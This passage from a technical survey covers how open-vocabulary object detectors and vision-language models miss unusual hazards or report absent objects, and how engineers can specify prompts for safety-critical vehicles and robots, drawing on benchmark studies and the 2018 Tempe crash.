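Instead of listing every object, engineers can prompt a detector with a single broad word such as "obstacle". *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) was one of the first papers to test this idea, using four open-vocabulary detectors on three collections of unusual road scenes. Average precision (AP) here runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

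| Benchmark | Unusual objects | Best detector | Prompt | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | Toys, bottles, sleighs and tree stumps on roads | Grounding DINO | "foreground objects" | 48.3 |
| LostAndFound | Small hazards at different distances | Grounding DINO | "objects", or "living beings" where the hazards were people | 25.4 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Very large objects, mostly animals | YOLO-World | "foreground big objects", "sheep" and "animals" | 21.2 |

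These scores are optimistic in one respect. The researchers tried several prompts and chose different ones for each collection, but a car has to use the same prompts for every obstacle it meets. The prompts for RoadAnomaly21 name the most common animal in that collection.

Small changes to the catch-all prompt had large effects. On RoadObstacle21, Grounding DINO's AP was 48.3 with "foreground objects", 39.8 with "objects on road" and 15.2 with "unexpected objects on road". Whether something is unexpected depends on the situation, not on its appearance, which may be why that last prompt scored so low. A similar prompt about unusual items on an isolated road made the detector draw boxes around ordinary cars. Putting two prompts into one text lowered AP to 21.9, while running them separately and combining the boxes gave 48.5. At a threshold of 0.1, the separate runs together found 457 of 557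 objects (82 percent), with 350 false boxes in 447 images. They detected large objects far better than small ones.

An open vocabulary alone did not make a detector good at finding these objects. YOLO-World found 164 of the 557, while YOLOv8, a conventional detector with COCO's 80 classes, found 412. YOLOv8 has no class for most of these objects, so it presumably gave many of its correct boxes the wrong name. It also produced 3,994 false boxes.

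Mütze and colleagues compared catch-all prompts on the 179 LostAndFound photographs from the previous section. On their main score, which is close to AP50 and runs from 0 to 1, Grounding DINO scored 0.65 with the bare word "object" and 0.07 with "obstacle on the street". With "object", the detector found 154 of the 179 labelled objects but also drew 1,888 other boxes, more than ten per image. Only one object per photograph has a label, so many of those boxes may surround real things such as parked cars, but the planner would still have to work out which ones matter.

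The best catch-all prompt for one detector can miss most objects when used with another. YOLO-World did best with "object on the street". With "object" alone, it found only 22 of the 179, although it produced no false boxes.

"Obstacle" is a natural word for an engineer because it describes what an object does to a vehicle. A mattress is an obstacle on a motorway but not in a bedroom, though it looks the same in both places. People seldom caption a picture of a mattress as an obstacle, so models probably get little training that connects the two. This makes "obstacle" a rare name in the sense of the earlier results, though it is a common English word. The more successful catch-alls describe what the camera can see, which is a distinct thing in the foreground.

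### Misses that depend on position

Mütze and colleagues also studied which unusual objects detectors overlook. They used an image generator to replace the real object in each photograph with something new. For variety, they combined up to four random nouns from WordNet into one request, which produced strange hybrids. After discarding failed pictures, they had 3,539 images. Grounding DINO with the prompt "object" missed 582 of the new objects, or 16 percent, compared with 14 percent of the real ones.

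The misses clustered in certain scenes, whatever the generator had painted there. The researchers made four versions of the collection with different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene. These counts had a correlation of about 0.90 to 0.96 between versions, and of 0.44 to 0.61 with misses of the real objects. The new object was in the same place in every version of a scene, so either the scene or the object's position could explain the clustering.

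To separate the two, the researchers selected several scenes and painted about 2,000 random objects into each, at random points on the road. Scenes that had seemed easy had areas where Grounding DINO usually missed the object, and difficult scenes had areas where it nearly always found one. When the researchers painted only robots into a nuImages scene, they again found clusters of misses. The areas changed with the scene, the prompt and the detector, so a designer could not mark a single blind spot on the camera image.

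The experiment painted every object into a space of 100 by 130 pixels, wherever it stood on the road. A real object looks smaller when farther away, so some of the painted ones were the wrong size for their position, which might explain some of the misses. The painted objects could also look artificial. Even so, the results are a reason to test a catch-all prompt with the same object at many positions, because a detector that finds a box in the middle of the lane may miss the same box near the kerb.

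### Letting a language model write the list

A system can prompt a multimodal language model to list the objects in an image, then have a detector search for each name instead of one broad word. *LLM-Guided Agentic Object Detection for Open-World Understanding* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with Gemma-3 as the language model and YOLO-World as the detector.

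The researchers tested the system on COCO-OOD, a set of 504 images with 1,655 objects from outside COCO's classes. It found 71 percent of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were correct. Grounding DINO's detections were correct more often, at 83 percent, but it found only 28 percent of the objects. In another scene, the system found and named a cardboard box on the ground that a closed-set detector had missed, without anyone having to guess beforehand that a box would be there.

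It did much worse on images with many labelled objects. When the evaluators ignored names and used fairly lenient overlap thresholds, its AP was 0.61 on COCO-OOD, 0.25 on ordinary COCO images and 0.15 on LVIS, on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason is that "object" has no fixed meaning. A person in a car could count as two objects, or the list could also include a shirt, a head, four tyres and several doors. The instruction can make the list more or less detailed, but Mumcu and colleagues could not get a consistent level of detail across scenes. Changing the instruction to ask for moving vehicles reduced the output for one picture to a single bicycle, so the wording of the instruction is also part of the safety specification.

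In a vehicle, the language model can also cause the system to miss objects. If it leaves out the tree stump, YOLO-World never looks for it, and if it gives the stump a name that YOLO-World barely knows, the search may fail. Mumcu and colleagues acknowledge that running a language model on every frame could take too much computing power for real-time use. The list can also change from one frame to the next, so no reviewer can approve it in advance. A safer use is to run the language model on recorded drives and have engineers consider its suggestions for a fixed list. The system could also add names during operation, as long as it never removes approved ones.

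### Detecting objects without a prompt

Some detectors need no query list from the user. In YOLOE's prompt-free mode, a special embedding first picks out anything that looks like an object, and the model then names each one by comparing it with a built-in list of 4,585 tags. *Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) points out that this list is still finite. The list's makers extracted it from 14 million captions and added about a thousand missing terms by hand, and many of its entries don't name objects.

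Allgeuer and colleagues compared YOLOE with their own system, AnomNOVIC, on a humanoid robot that works at a table. AnomNOVIC learns what the empty table looks like from 7,500 pictures that needed no manual labelling. It then reconstructs each new picture as it would look without objects, and treats any large difference from the original as something that doesn't belong. It also predicts directly which pixels belong to added objects. A separate classifier names each region from about 43,000 nouns, so the user doesn't have to supply a list.

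On 38 pictures of 48 unusual objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, the best version of AnomNOVIC found and correctly named 82.6 percent. YOLOE reached 14.2 percent at best, and often gave wrong names with high confidence. On a larger test with 17 kinds of object, giving the large version of YOLOE the correct list of names did not improve its AP50, which was 23.7 without the list and 22.5 with it. These pictures contained small objects, reflections and distortion from a wide-angle lens, so recognition was probably a bigger problem than the vocabulary.

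How often a name appeared in training also affected AnomNOVIC. Its classifier learns from artificial captions, so the frequency of each noun is easy to change. Leaving out the least common nouns lowered accuracy on the unusual objects from 80.3 to 76.6 percent. The researchers then used a language model to estimate how likely each noun was to turn up in their laboratory, and gave the likelier nouns more weight. With this weighting, leaving out the rare nouns lowered accuracy only from 82.6 to 82.1 percent. A team that knows where its robot will work can therefore improve the vocabulary without photographing every object.

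AnomNOVIC was much better at finding objects than at naming them. When the evaluators ignored names, its AP50 on the larger test was 88.2, compared with 43 to 49 when the name also had to be right. A robot that only has to avoid an object could use the box and disregard the name. But the system needs a place whose normal appearance it can learn. Allgeuer and colleagues also tried it with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, which is a fixed space, and showed examples where it worked. A public road keeps changing, so there is no empty version to compare it with. The system also takes about half a second per picture, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 75 centimetres. That time excludes an optional step that makes the boxes more precise, which was used for the 82.6 percent result.

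## Detecting what is expected instead of what is there

A detector can also fail on a listed object whose name was common in its training data. It may report a fire extinguisher on an empty bracket because extinguishers usually hang there, or miss a person lying on a motorway because the people in its training images were mostly standing on pavements. Such errors come from a language prior, an expectation learned from text and images that biases the model's output towards what is usual, whatever the image shows.

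### Why a prompt favours presence

A text-prompted detector returns boxes for the object named in the prompt. Most designs have no separate output for "not here", so they indicate absence only by scoring every candidate box below the threshold. Grounding DINO scores 900 candidates per image. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of passing the threshold by mistake, at least one would pass in 8.6 percent of the images that don't contain the object.

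An object's surroundings also affect its score, usually for good reason. Carion and colleagues point out that a single region often contains too little information to identify what is in it, so the model needs the rest of the image. An orange smudge at the end of a row of traffic cones is probably another cone, but the same inference is wrong when the smudge is an orange bag.

Training may do little to correct this. A detector learns to reject a phrase only from images that don't show the named thing, and most phrases chosen at random are too easy to reject. For example, a detector that has learned to reject "giraffe" in a picture of a kitchen may still accept "kettle" when there is only a toaster.

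### Which error is worse

Expectations can cause a false alarm when an absent object would suit the scene, or a miss when a real object appears somewhere unusual. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) mentions a known example of a miss, in which an image classifier fails to recognise a cow on a beach because there is no grass.

For a car that brakes on the detector's output, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than detecting one who isn't there, since the car may hit someone. A false detection makes the car brake for nothing, which does little harm in a car park but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. A designer therefore can't just lower the threshold to remove misses, because the car would also brake for shadows more often.

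If an inspection robot's detector is biased towards reporting the object named in its prompt, a search for hazards becomes overcautious, but a check of safeguards becomes dangerous. When the robot looks for spills, a false detection sends somebody on an unnecessary walk, and a miss leaves the spill on the floor. When it checks that a saw still has its guard, a false detection passes an unsafe machine, and a miss only sends somebody to look. False detections are also the more serious error when checking for helmets on a building site.

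### Boxes around objects that are absent

Most detection tests reveal little about false alarms of this kind. The main results of LexiDet-OVD, for example, come only from images that contain the prompted object. Thakur and Singhal also ran each plain class name on every COCO image, whether or not the object was there. Grounding DINO's AP50 fell from 83.3 on images containing the object to 59.0 in this test, and OWL-ViT's fell from 62.3 to 50.1.

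A smaller pilot on 100 images prompted OWL-ViT only for classes that the annotators had not marked in the image. It used all the equivalent wordings of each class, 17,947 queries in total. With a threshold of 0.10, 649 queries (3.6 percent) returned at least one box. Each image lacked about 28 of the 30 classes, so a list with one wording per class would produce a false box for roughly one name per image. Some of the returned boxes may surround real objects that the annotators overlooked.

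The wording also affected false alarms. Of the 2,799 pairings of an image with a class absent from it, 176 produced a box under some equivalent wordings but not others. Raising the threshold would remove many of the false boxes, but it could also remove correct ones, since the real person at the food truck scored only 0.199 under the better of two prompts.

Kim and colleagues also measured false alarms for "person" on 4,400 of their forest images with nobody in them, 180 of which showed no belongings either. With the full list of belongings in the prompt and a threshold of 0.25, GLIP falsely detected a person in every image, averaging about 21 false detections per image. OmDet-Turbo falsely detected a person in 43 percent of the images and Grounding DINO in 27 percent.

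OWLv2 raised no false alarms, but this may be due more to its low confidence scores than to an ability to tell when an object is absent. At a threshold of 0.5, it also missed every real person in the "person"-only test.

The table gives the number of false "person" boxes at the 0.25 threshold, before and after fine-tuning on forest images.

| Detector | "person" alone | Person and belongings |
|---|---|---|
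| Grounding DINO | 3,977 → 5,172 | 1,467 → 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 → 27,913 | 91,457 → 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 → 3,790 | 2,642 → 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 → 216 | 0 → 216 |

With "person" as the only prompt, 74 percent of Grounding DINO's false boxes before fine-tuning coincided with a belonging. Adding the names of belongings to the prompt removed almost two thirds of the false boxes before fine-tuning and 94 percent after it. An empty jacket resembles a person, and the added names may have helped by giving the detector a better match for it, but Kim and colleagues caution that this is only one possible explanation. In fine-tuned GLIP, adding the names removed about 25,000 false boxes, but only about 4,000 of those had coincided with a belonging, so the longer prompt probably changed the predictions in other ways too.

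Naming objects that resemble the target can therefore reduce false alarms in a fusion-based detector. But before fine-tuning, the same full list made Grounding DINO lose more real people than it recovered. A team has to test the list on scenes with and without the target, because each test alone would favour a different choice.

### Scenes that mislead a model every time

A car can ignore a false detection that lasts one frame by waiting a few frames, but this doesn't help if the scene itself causes the error, because the next frame shows the same scene. Augustin and colleagues searched for such repeatable errors in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They asked the models "Can you see a … in this image?" for each of 380 objects.

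Their program first looked for images likely to mislead the vision-language model. In one version, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In another, an image generator adjusted its pictures until the vision-language model answered "yes" but OWLv2, used as a check, did not detect the object. The program then searched a web collection for real photographs similar to these descriptions or pictures. Whenever a photograph misled the model, the program retrieved 50 more like it to see whether the error repeated.

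It found more than 950,000 misleading images in over 19,000 groups. Some of the associations make sense, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats or a cello in pictures of sheet music. Others are hard to guess, such as a leopard in pictures of beads or a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. When people checked ten images per object for one of the models, 5.2 percent contained the object and 7.8 percent were unclear, so most of the errors were real.

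Many of the images also misled models that were not used in the search, at average rates from 11 percent for Llama 3.2-VL to 60 percent for one research model. Augustin and colleagues turned 1,341 of the hardest images into a benchmark. Three other models correctly rejected the absent object in only 41 to 60 percent of them, compared with 95 to 97 percent on POPE, an older test built from COCO. Augustin and colleagues selected images that had misled other models, so their results don't predict error rates in ordinary scenes.

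The models are from 2025 or earlier, and none is an open-vocabulary detector. The study can't show how often OWLv2 makes such errors, because the program discarded every image in which OWLv2 reported the object. But a safety team could adapt the method by retrieving scenes similar to each false alarm in its recorded drives and checking whether the detector fails on those too. The images it fails on can then serve as training data. Training one model, PaliGemma, on its own errors raised its accuracy on the new benchmark from 56.4 to 68.0 percent, with slight losses on captioning and some other tests.

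Misleading cues affect SAM 3 as well. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited 2,146 images so that an object stayed in place but its surface, surroundings or material suggested something else. For instance, when they moved a teddy bear into a snowy landscape, SAM 3 outlined it with high confidence for the prompt "polar bear". The mask was accurate even though the image contained no polar bear, so a high-quality mask does not prove that the prompted object is there.

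### When an essential part is missing

Expectations are especially strong for the parts of familiar objects. A bicycle nearly always has a front wheel, so a model could answer "yes" to a question about the wheel without closely processing the image. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MissingBench-Verified* with 452 pairs of images. Each pair consists of a real photograph and a copy from which they removed one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout or an aircraft's tail fin. The pairs come from 175 photographs and cover 387 part names. They made 64 percent of the copies with a generative editor and the rest with a manual eraser.

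They ran three open-vocabulary detectors on all the images with the part's name as the prompt, and took the highest score of any box as the detector's answer. To measure how well the scores separate the two sets, they used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen edited image, with ties counting half:

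$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{orig}} > s_{\text{edit}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{orig}} = s_{\text{edit}})$$

A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show how often each detector reported the part at its default threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | Part reported, originals | Part reported, edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.635 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
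| YOLOE-26 | 0.593 | 16.6% | 9.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.490 | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Grounding DINO did no better than chance. OWLv2 did somewhat better but still reported the missing part in three quarters of the edited copies. YOLOE-26 rarely reported a part, whether it was present or missing. Choosing another threshold would not make any of them reliable. At the threshold that kept 95 percent of the real parts, no detector's average accuracy across originals and copies exceeded 53.1 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

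Expectation is probably not the only cause. The score could come from a box anywhere in the image, so a bicycle's rear wheel might match "front wheel". A detector that responds to "wheel" and ignores "front" would fail this test even if it had no expectation about bicycles. Either way, an inspection robot using the detector would pass a bicycle whose front wheel is missing.

Luo and colleagues gave the same task to nine vision-language models released in 2026. Each model received one image and had to classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models were right on 94 to 100 percent of the originals, but gave the correct answer, "not visible", on only 40 to 70 percent of the edited copies. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the edited copies, at 70.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 54.2 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9 percent. All nine models missed the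 same 73 absences. Three people who did not know which images were edited answered 98 percent of the edited copies correctly.

When the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one, the models ranked in the same order, so the form of the question was not the main problem. After the researchers corrected for parts that were present but left off the lists, the models' detection rates for missing parts ranged from 40 to 67 percent.

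Luo and colleagues tested whether a detector's output could correct the language models by giving them a simulated report that a detector had not found the part. The average rate of correct "not visible" answers rose from 50.6 to 57.7 percent when the report came before the question, and to 66.1 percent when it followed the model's first answer with a request to reconsider. Even then, 44 to 85 percent of a model's original errors remained. A real detector would probably help less, since OWLv2 and Grounding DINO would usually have reported finding the part. The researchers gave the report only when it was true, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers a false report would overturn.

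They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It separated originals from edited copies with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 in nearly every layer. The model's immediate answer reached an AUROC of 0.82, and its answer after written reasoning was right for only 29 percent of the edited copies. The model may detect that the part is missing and still give the expected answer, but the classifier may instead have detected traces of the editing. In a related test, image regions far from the missing part revealed the edit just as well as the region where the part had been.

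Editing traces also limit the benchmark as a whole. On a scale from 1 to 5, the annotators rated visible artefacts at 2.8 for the edited copies and 1.4 for the originals. A machine that has really lost its guard may show bolt holes or an exposed blade, which an editor might paint over, so error rates on real machines could be higher or lower. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the three annotators' own answers decided which images went back for re-editing, and 21 went back at least once. This can explain only a small part of a gap of at least 27 points.

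To check whether a part is present, a robot can compare the machine with a reference picture of the same machine in good order, much as AnomNOVIC compares a table with its empty state. This is a better option than prompting a detector for the part. A team that does use a prompt needs test images with the part removed, because tests on intact machines alone would have made Grounding DINO look 90 percent reliable.

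### SAM 3's presence score

SAM 3 tackles false alarms by separating two questions that other detectors combine. A component called the presence token looks at the whole image and estimates the probability that the named thing is there at all. Each of the 200 candidate boxes then needs only a score for how well it matches, on the assumption that the thing is present. Carion and colleagues multiply the two:

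$$s_i = P(\text{candidate } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{object present}) \times P(\text{object present})$$

Suppose a toaster gets a match score of 0.9 for "kettle" because it is the most kettle-like thing in the kitchen. If the presence score is 0.2, the final score is 0.18, and the usual threshold of 0.5 removes the box. With a separate presence score, the candidates' match scores don't have to reflect the whole scene. Carion and colleagues found that this requirement can interfere with placing a box precisely. The match scores are trained only on images that contain the object. Training them on images without it as well lowered the overall score, cgF₁, from 54.0 to 52.2.

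The presence token needs difficult examples of absence to learn from. The training data therefore includes hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are not in an image but that an earlier version of SAM 3 had masked anyway. In the main human-checked training set, 88.5 percent of image-phrase pairs are negative. The table shows what each measure contributed on SA-Co/Gold. The two experiments used different, shortened training runs, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable.

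| Experiment | cgF₁ | Presence (MCC) | Mask matching (pmF₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 50.7 | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| With presence token | 52.2 | 0.82 | 63.4 |
| No hard negatives | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 hard negatives per image | 39.4 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 30 hard negatives per image | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The hard negatives helped much more than the presence token, and the first five per image accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Mask matching barely changed, so the model could already outline objects well and mainly needed training in rejecting phrases that don't match the image. A team that fine-tunes a detector for its own site can apply this by running its prompts on scenes without the hazard and adding the false alarms to the training data as negatives.

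SAM 3 is still worse than people at detecting whether the prompted object is present, with an MCC of 0.82 against 0.94. When Carion and colleagues replaced its presence score with the output of a separate language model trained to check masks, MCC rose to 0.86 and cgF₁ rose from 54.0 to 61.2. The gain was largest on the prompts with a single word changed, such as "red rose" for a pink rose, where MCC rose from 0.76 to 0.91, nearly the human level.

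### When the presence score hides an object

Multiplying by a low presence score can also remove a box that is in the right place. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, November 2026) tested this on COD10K, a collection of photographs of camouflaged animals. Given the prompt "camouflaged object", SAM 3 returned a detection above its threshold in 2 percent of the images, and its output had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.010 with the labelled animals. Setting the presence score to 1, with no other change, raised the overlap to 0.469, so the model had located many of the animals but its low presence scores had removed them.

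The wording of the prompt can trigger this suppression. On photographs that all contain transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93 percent of the images and "see-through object" in 1 percent. Wu and colleagues also examined a second output, which marks the pixels that match the prompt, before the presence score affected it. This output located the glass about equally well with either phrase, with an overlap with the labels of 0.878 for "glass" and 0.840 for "see-through object". In all 18 pairs of phrases they compared, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the description.

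This is awkward for anyone writing a hazard list, because descriptions such as "see-through obstacle" or "hidden object" state why a thing is dangerous rather than what it is. For Spot's glass doors, "glass door" would be a better first prompt. But even a good noun can fail. When Wu and colleagues prompted SAM 3 with the name of each camouflaged animal, it still returned nothing in a third of the images, although the pixel output overlapped well with the animals. Rare names may explain some of these failures, but a car faces a similar problem with a deer at the edge of a wood.

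Setting the presence score to 1 permanently would bring back the false alarms. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on seven kinds of prompt, including camouflaged objects, shadows, mirrors and edges, and on separate images that lacked the named thing.

| Version | Gives an answer when the thing is present | Gives no answer when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 as released | 35.9% | 99.6% |
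| Presence score set to 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| SAM 3 fully fine-tuned | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Separate trained presence component | 98.8% | 84.7% |

The first column counts any answer, even a badly placed one. The last two rows show that training can recover most of the lost objects with a much smaller increase in false alarms, but only for the kinds of prompt used in that training. Full fine-tuning also made SAM 3 worse at other prompts, lowering its cgF₁ on SA-Co/Gold from 53.9 to 48.7, mainly because the model became less accurate at predicting whether the prompted object was present. Wu and colleagues avoided that loss by running their trained component alongside an unchanged SAM 3.

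The presence score creates a further risk for a hazard detector because all the boxes for a phrase share it. Suppose three pedestrians in fog have match scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the presence score is 0.45. Their final scores are 0.43, 0.41 and 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 removes all three. At that threshold, a presence score below 0.5 removes every box, however high its match score. One clearly visible person might raise the shared score enough to keep the others above the threshold, so a single, half-hidden pedestrian is the harder case.

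A team that uses SAM 3 to detect hazards should therefore record the two scores separately and choose a presence threshold for each hazard, using both scenes where the object is hard to see and scenes where it is absent. Instead of discarding a box with a high match score and a low presence score, the robot could slow down and look again. When the prompt names a safeguard, such a box should count as "not confirmed". Carion and colleagues set the presence score to 1 for counting tasks, where they already know that the object is in the picture, but an inspection robot that did so would be assuming that the object is present, which is what it was sent to check.

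## Writing down what the component must detect

Before a team can choose a threshold for a hazard, it has to decide what counts as that hazard. Even "pedestrian" has no complete definition. Perception engineers had this problem long before text prompts, and they mostly used labelled data and labelling rules instead of a complete definition. A team that uses a phrase instead of labelled data needs a prompt specification, which is a controlled record of definitions, exact prompts, thresholds, model version and examples.

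### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each piece of software must do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a pedestrian detector can't meet this assumption, because rules capture only part of a human category. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But someone in a wheelchair doesn't fit that description. Conversely, nearly every pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but so are dogs and litter bins. The first rule is a sufficient condition and the second a necessary one:

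$$C_{\text{suf}}(I) \Rightarrow F(I) = \text{yes}, \qquad F(I) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow C_{\text{nec}}(I)$$

Here $F(I) = \text{yes}$ means that image $I$ shows a pedestrian. A complete definition would need one condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Without it, engineers have only separate necessary and sufficient conditions, and they have to use examples for the cases these leave undecided, including wheelchair users.

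Formal logic doesn't remove the difficulty, because a program that checks the first rule needs definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to write. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) show the same problem with an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. Their logical formula specifies the order of events exactly. But their monitor detects a cone by checking whether CLIP's similarity between the image and a caption exceeds 0.4, so the meaning of "cone" still depends on a text embedding and a threshold.

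Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute either. A specification covers every possible input, while a training set is finite and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. They also estimated what share of the standard's recommended checks engineers can still use, weighting each check by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply, even if people can understand the software. A specification is valuable even when nobody can understand the network, because 97 percent of the testing methods then apply, though only 26 percent of the verification methods do.

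*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. It attributes the gap to the complexity of the surroundings and of the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. With machine learning, engineers don't have to write the rules, but they then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. Text prompts have the same drawback, because typing "pedestrian" is much quicker than showing that the detector responds to the right people.

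### What teams have used instead

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies about how they set requirements. One interviewee described starting from a goal such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system. Others found that this approach did not work for the learned components. They could often work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw boxes to achieve it. One wondered how to tell whether a dataset covered "enough variety of children". Some teams therefore began with rough requirements and refined them by testing scenarios.

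*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis of the same interviews, identified inconsistent labels and missing labelling guidelines as the most critical annotation problems. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in later interviews with 20 people. Guidelines could leave it unclear whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian, and supervisors sometimes changed a label because they read the instructions differently. One interviewee said that fixing labelling errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a negotiation card and a scenario-based template for writing down annotation requirements.

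These studies are small and concern conventional detectors. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that it is contradictory to want concise guidelines that also cover every detail. That remark still applies especially well to prompts, because a prompt is an extremely concise guideline, often a single word.

Prompts do solve one problem from the interviews. One person interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues labelled many classes because it was hard to know which ones the team would need later. With an open-vocabulary detector, a team can add a class later without labelling it for training, but it still needs labelled images to test the new class.

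### Requirements that a team can check

Engineers can't write a complete definition, but they can write partial requirements and check those. For example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify a pedestrian" into a measurable rule that no box may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. However, a box around just the pedestrian's legs would also satisfy this rule, as would a detector that returns no boxes, so engineers also need rules for minimum coverage and recall.

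Other partial requirements state what should make no difference. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that moving a pedestrian to another part of the image, or adding snow, should not change the answer. But heavy enough snow hides anyone, so the requirement needs a limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set that limit by measuring human performance. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images altered by frost, blur, changes in brightness and five other effects. For each effect, the researchers estimated how much visible change people could tolerate before their performance suffered. They measured the change as

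$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing has degraded. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as zero. For frost, the limit for correct recognition was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with $\Delta_v \le 0.84$ as on the originals.

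Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers this way and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. They also defined the requirement for detection but did not test any detectors. That requirement sets a useful limit for bad weather, but it compares the model only with its own performance in clear weather. A detector that misses 30 percent of wheelchair users on clear days would pass if it missed no more of them in frost. The team has to set the required recall on clear days separately.

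A different approach starts from the errors the rest of the system can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) begins with a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, such as a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. It then uses "perception contracts", which set bounds on perception, to correct the vision model's output so that the whole system stays safe. This suits measurements such as distance, but it is less clear how it would help when the detector misses a person, since there is no measurement to correct.

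### Categories and the 2018 crash in Tempe

A poor set of categories can contribute to a death even when the sensors detect the person. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The vehicle used fixed categories rather than text prompts. It had categories for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects, and an object's category affected how the software predicted its movement.

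The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline shows what happened instead:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
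| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing categories were dangerous because the software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its category changed. With each new label, it therefore lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assumed no destination for pedestrians there, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

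The categories were only one of several causes. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, and its software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The NTSB also criticised the company's safety culture.

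Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. That version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version included other changes, the result doesn't show how much the category rules contributed.

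In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, PBL argued that a hazard analysis would surely have exposed the unsuitable categories. A query list needs the same analysis. A text-prompted detector can also change its label for an object from frame to frame, for example from "person" to "bicycle". The specification should therefore state how the planner handles each label, unnamed objects, and label changes.

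### From a hazard to a prompt specification

Suppose a delivery robot travels along pavements at 1.5 metres per second, and its makers want to use a text-prompted detector to protect people. In the hazard analysis, they list the ways the robot could hurt someone. It could run into a person lying on the ground or knock a child off a scooter. It could also do harm by stopping on a dropped kerb when it detects a wheelchair user crossing the road, because that person then can't get off the road. The robot therefore has to distinguish wheelchairs from other objects so that it can clear the ramp for them.

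The engineers then decide whom the robot must protect. They include everyone on or near its path, in any posture and with any mobility aid. This explicitly covers wheelchair users and people lying down, who don't fit the rule about a standing figure, and children on scooters, who move much faster than someone walking. Here is a shortened version of the specification:

| Item | Entry | Where it takes effect |
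|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "person", "wheelchair", "kick scooter", "stroller", "sleeping bag" | Detector |
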